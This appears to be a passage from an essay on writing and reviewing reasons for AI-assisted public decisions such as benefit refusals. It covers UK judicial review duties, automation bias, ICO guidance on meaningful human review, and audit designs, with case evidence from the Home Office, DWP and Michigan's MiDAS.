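Whether to have the biopsy is a different question. Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable output can justify a belief without justifying an action. In their example, a system predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, so greater accuracy would not by itself settle their disagreement. A system that recommends treatments may already have an answer to such questions built in.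 Véliz and colleagues worry that patients cannot tell what assumptions an opaque system contains about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life.

Babic and colleagues also limit their argument. They would accept an opaque system for detecting irregular heartbeats, but not for deciding which patients get a scarce dialysis machine. For that decision they want a readable model whose rules everyone knows in advance, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because the patients who miss out are entitled to a fair procedure.

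In other cases there is a fact, but nobody can observe it. Lazar mentions a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because a system predicts that the defendant would be arrested again if released. Nobody will find out whether that would have happened.

The benefit decision combines a fact with a rule. How far the claimant walked on a given day is a fact, but under the statute her entitlement depends on whether she can walk 50 metres *reliably*. Under the rules for the UK's main disability benefit, a person counts as able to do an activity only if they can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and in a reasonable time. Applying that test still requires someone to judge, for example, how many stops are too many.

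The 95% figure does not show that decision, because it measures agreement with a panel that had to interpret the word. Suppose the panel counted people who can walk 50 metres with several rests as able to walk reliably, and a court later rules that they are not. If the ruling changes the right answer for 1,500 of the 10,000 claims, and the system had agreed with the panel on all 1,500, its accuracy falls from 95% to 80% even though its outputs are the same. An authority could retrain the system to follow the ruling, but it could not have cited the system's accuracy as a reason for the court to rule differently.

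## Writing and reviewing the reasons for an AI-assisted decision

An authority needs a ground for refusing the claimant with lung disease, even if its system is accurate. The caseworker can honestly state a ground only if she based her decision on it, so the authority has to organise her work before she drafts the letter.

### A drafting procedure

The following procedure combines legal requirements with precautions that the experiments suggest. No law prescribes it as a whole, and an authority should test it before relying on it.

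1. The caseworker reads the file and records a provisional decision, with her main ground, before the software shows her the AI's output. (Physicians who saw the AI's answer first seemed to defer to it more.)
2. She identifies the legal test, the evidence on each part of it and the claimant's main arguments, with page references.
3. She opens the AI's output and records what it contributed. If it changes her mind, she names the evidence in the file that now persuades her. The system's general accuracy is a good reason to reread the file, but it is not a ground for refusal under the statute.
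4. She adds the system's error rate on comparable claims and any sign of doubt about this one, such as low confidence, missing data or a conflict with her first view.
5. She states what evidence would change the outcome, and how and by when the claimant can contest it.
6. The authority keeps her first view, the AI's output, the version of the system and a log of when she opened each document.

In step 3, she has to separate the factors that moved the score from the authority's own grounds. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules from October 2026, draws this distinction and shows how specific a ground has to be. A rejected job applicant can do little if told only that the employer considered "employment information". An applicant who is told that they had four months of relevant experience and needed twelve can dispute the record or the way the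 employer applied the requirement.

The doctor can follow the same order. She records "old scar" before she opens the system's reading of the scan, and afterwards tells the man about the disagreement and what could resolve it.

### The same refusal written twice

The facts and figures in both letters are invented. A language model could write the first letter from only the score and the list of factors.

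> Thank you for your application. We have carefully considered your medical history and personal circumstances with the help of an advanced assessment system. Your claim scored 31, and an award requires 40. The factors that contributed most to this result were the absence of any hospital admission in the past year, your part-time job and your low number of prescriptions. Together, these factors indicate that your condition, although undoubtedly difficult, does not limit your mobility enough for an award.

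The second follows the procedure.

> We have refused your claim because we find you can reliably walk 50 metres unaided. By "reliably" we mean safely, repeatedly and in a reasonable time. We accept that you have chronic lung disease. You told us that you stop four times on the 200-metre walk to the shop, which would mean walking about 40 metres at a time. Your physiotherapist's report of 12 March (page 2) records that you walk 300 metres on most days without stopping. We preferred the report because she watched you walk on three visits and we have no later medical evidence. A computer system also recommended refusal, but the caseworker had already read your file and reached the same view. The system counted your lack of hospital admissions against you. We did not, because people can be severely breathless without going into hospital. Specialists checked 200 of the system's recommendations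 to refuse people with lung disease and disagreed with 30. The system marked its result in your case as uncertain. We would probably change our decision if a new walking test or a letter from your specialist showed that you usually have to stop within 50 metres. You can ask us to reconsider by 14 January and then appeal to an independent tribunal. You can also ask for the report, the caseworker's notes and the system's output.

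| Reader | With the first letter | With the second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Can correct the three listed facts, but does not learn that the dispute is about how far she walks | Can reply that her lungs got worse in June, and knows which evidence to get |
| Reviewer | Can confirm that 31 is less than 40 | Can open page 2 of the report, look for later evidence and compare the letter with the caseworker's first view |
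| Court | Would probably find the reasons inadequate, without learning whether the refusal was sound | Can decide whether the authority interpreted "reliably" correctly and had a rational basis for preferring the report |

A language model could write the second letter too, so the log is the only way to check whether the caseworker read the file first. The second letter is also more persuasive, so it may be more likely than the first to discourage a justified appeal if the physiotherapist's report is wrong.

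### What an authority must find out about its system

In the UK, an authority's duty to inform itself comes from *Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in the short time before the school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to introduce comprehensive schools instead, but he lost in the House of Lords. Huq explains that Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had never established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

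The caseworker has to decide whether the claimant can reliably walk 50 metres, so she asks the wrong question if she considers only whether the score is below 40. If she relies on the score to decide whether the claimant can walk that distance, the authority needs to know how well the score predicts this ability.

The duty to inquire has limits. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the court held that an authority decides how far to inquire, unless no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is, because information about reliability becomes central once an authority depends heavily on a system. Both views would count against an authority that had never asked about errors. They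 could lead to different results if the authority had accepted a supplier's brief assurance, because a court might consider that careless but not irrational.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, argues for a "heightened" duty where AI helps officials decide asylum claims. The Home Office would have to assess how often its tools are inaccurate, whether they are biased or make decisions worse, and whether something other than AI would save as much time. It would also have to keep monitoring the tools. The opinion is advice to one side of a dispute, but Kumar-Banerjee's *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (2026) describes a recent case that suggests a more demanding duty in some immigration detention decisions.

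The caseworker needs only a short version of the findings: what the score predicts, what evidence the system cannot take into account, how often its refusals are wrong and for whom, and what its uncertainty indicators mean. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advised in 2019 that reviewers should know roughly how often a system could be wrong and be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding it.

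### When deferring to a system is unlawful

*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) identifies three existing grounds on which a claimant could challenge a decision that an official in effect left to a computer. The official may have ignored relevant evidence, breached the *Tameside* duty, or fettered her discretion by following the system without using her own judgement. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, courts had not yet applied these grounds to automation bias, but the principles are old. Sales cites a 1992 case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice.

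A claimant cannot assume that officials defer to computers. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments in which 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction they thought came from an algorithm than one they thought came from a person. Civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm's prediction, possibly because of a recent scandal over an algorithm that flagged benefit claimants partly by nationality. In one experiment, though, participants were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Officials may therefore trust a system selectively, which would not be visible in an overall figure for deference.

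If the caseworker overlooked the claimant's account of her walking, the claimant can challenge that omission without proving why it happened. To show that the whole office defers to the system, she needs data on how often staff depart from it, which the authority may not collect or publish. Sales suggested that the authority's duty to disclose relevant facts should apply before a claim begins, and that judges should be more willing to extend the three-month limit for bringing one.

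Data-protection law also makes it matter whether the caseworker really decides. Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM means automated decision-making), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
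- take the relevant data into account

She should do this for every decision, because spot-checks leave some people without any human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what she did.

An authority has a strong incentive to claim that its staff meet this test, because meeting it exempts the decision from the safeguards for solely automated decisions. If the claim is false, the decision itself may be unlawful, in addition to lacking a safeguard. The claimant's file is mostly health data, so a solely automated decision would be lawful only under narrow conditions, such as her explicit consent or a law that authorises it in the public interest.

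### How to tell that review has become a formality

Reviewers can assess some people properly while barely considering others. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers whose software scored job applicants. In one case study, managers were trained to review every applicant, but they concentrated on those marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button.

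A low override rate is the usual warning sign that staff are not properly checking the software's results, but it means little until the authority knows how many of those results were wrong. When Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, for example, job-centre staff changed the result for fewer than one person in 100.

The ICO's *Human review*, a guide to auditing AI, recommends logging each override and the reason for it. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays.

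Suppose three benefits offices each review 1,000 AI recommendations to refuse claims. Specialists who cannot see the recommendations judge a random sample of the claims, which gives an estimate of how many recommendations were wrong. Each office also slips 100 test files into the normal work. The AI's recommendation to refuse is known to be wrong in 50 of them and right in the other 50. All the figures are invented.

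| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides per 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Inserted errors caught | 9 of 50 (18%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Sound refusals overridden in the test | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Wrong refusals that would reach claimants | 82 | 2 | 90 |

Offices A and B both have an override rate of 2%, but review is close to a formality in A and works well in B. If A's staff catch 18% of the 100 real errors, they correct 18 and miss 82. The other two of their 20 overrides are mistakes.

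Staff in Office C override sound and unsound refusals equally often, so they would do as well by choosing at random. Office C still looks best if one compares only rates, because its staff override 10% of recommendations and 10% are wrong. The 50 sound files are needed to detect the problem, because an audit that inserted only errors would miss it.

With 50 inserted errors, Office A's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. That is precise enough to show a serious problem in the office but not to judge individual staff, who might each see only five errors. The office also has to make the test files resemble ordinary claims and withdraw them before anyone sends a letter. Staff should know that tests happen, but not which files are tests.

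An audit can also check the log. Caseworkers who record their first views seconds after opening a 60-page file, or whose reasons repeat the system's wording, are probably doing little review. The authority should also compare overrides across groups of claimants, given the Dutch result.

### Evidence from public authorities

The Home Office tested two language-model tools with asylum caseworkers in 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other searches information about applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the summaries cut the time spent reviewing a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, and that the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results with and without the tools.

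That comparison cannot show whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary, because technical specialists had already read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing users, none of whom thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of what influences their decisions, as the shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings showed.

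The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, which made them slow to check. Open Rights Group adds that the Home Office does not tell asylum seekers about the tool, so they cannot correct a summary. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a minister answered a question about inaccurate summaries in April 2026 by saying that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim. Even under that rule, a caseworker may overlook a fact that the summary left out.

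In one of its systems for detecting benefit fraud, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not show caseworkers the risk score and gives them a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases, according to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*. Caseworkers therefore cannot defer to the score or infer it from being given a case. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, investigated the system for three years but could not prove that the algorithm decides any claims.

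Another DWP model picks out requests for advance benefit payments that may be fraudulent, and an employee then reviews them. DWP reports in *Universal Credit Advances Model* that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk in 2024–25. This helps DWP allocate staff, but a flag is weak evidence about any one claimant. If 4% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, 12% of flagged requests would be, so an employee who assumed that a flagged claimant was guilty would be wrong 88% of the time.

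The clearest evidence from reversed decisions comes from Michigan, whose unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraud. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings and reversed about 85% of those the software made alone and 44% of those involving staff. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much they helped, but their involvement did not make the findings reliable. Appeals did not expose the scale of the problem sooner, partly because some people never saw the notices and missed the deadline to appeal.

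A more encouraging case comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault produced wrong risk scores for some calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The fault served as an unplanned test of how staff responded to errors. Staff could check each score against the caller's report and the county's records, whereas an asylum caseworker given a summary without references has to search the transcript to check it.

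### What the procedure costs

The most obvious drawback is the extra time. A summary saves 23 minutes because the caseworker reads less or reads faster, and much of that saving may disappear if she has to form her own view from the full transcript first. A benefits authority could limit the extra time by using the full procedure only for refusals. At ten extra minutes each, 2,000 refusals would add about 333 hours, or roughly nine working weeks for one person.

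Recording a first opinion can also make the caseworker reluctant to abandon it, so the authority may replace over-reliance on the AI with under-reliance. She could record her confidence along with her opinion, and send cases where she and the system disagree to a colleague who sees neither her opinion nor the AI's recommendation. The audit should also test for under-reliance by including sound AI recommendations in cases that caseworkers tend to misjudge.

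Authorities worry that disclosure will help people cheat. The Home Office refused to publish the instructions it gives its summary tool, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse. Open Rights Group finds this hard to understand, but an applicant who knew the instructions might try to tailor his interview to them. The second letter avoids most of the problem because it discloses the legal test and the evidence but not the system's weights.

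Where secrecy is justified, an independent body can inspect the system. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the DWP's analysis found the advances model more likely to refer non-UK nationals. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined classified information about the model on site and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in it. IMA (2026) gives no further detail. Both findings can be true because other inputs may correlate with nationality. An inspector therefore needs to check the model's results for each group as well as its inputs.

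Small agencies may have no outcome data. If specialists check 60 of an agency's claims and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. Agencies that use the same system could pool their checks, provided their claimants are similar. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether the *Tameside* duty and equality law can oblige public bodies to collect such data. Until an agency has it, step 4 can honestly say only "We do not know how often this system is wrong about people like you". A caseworker who has to write that has good reason to give the score very little weight.
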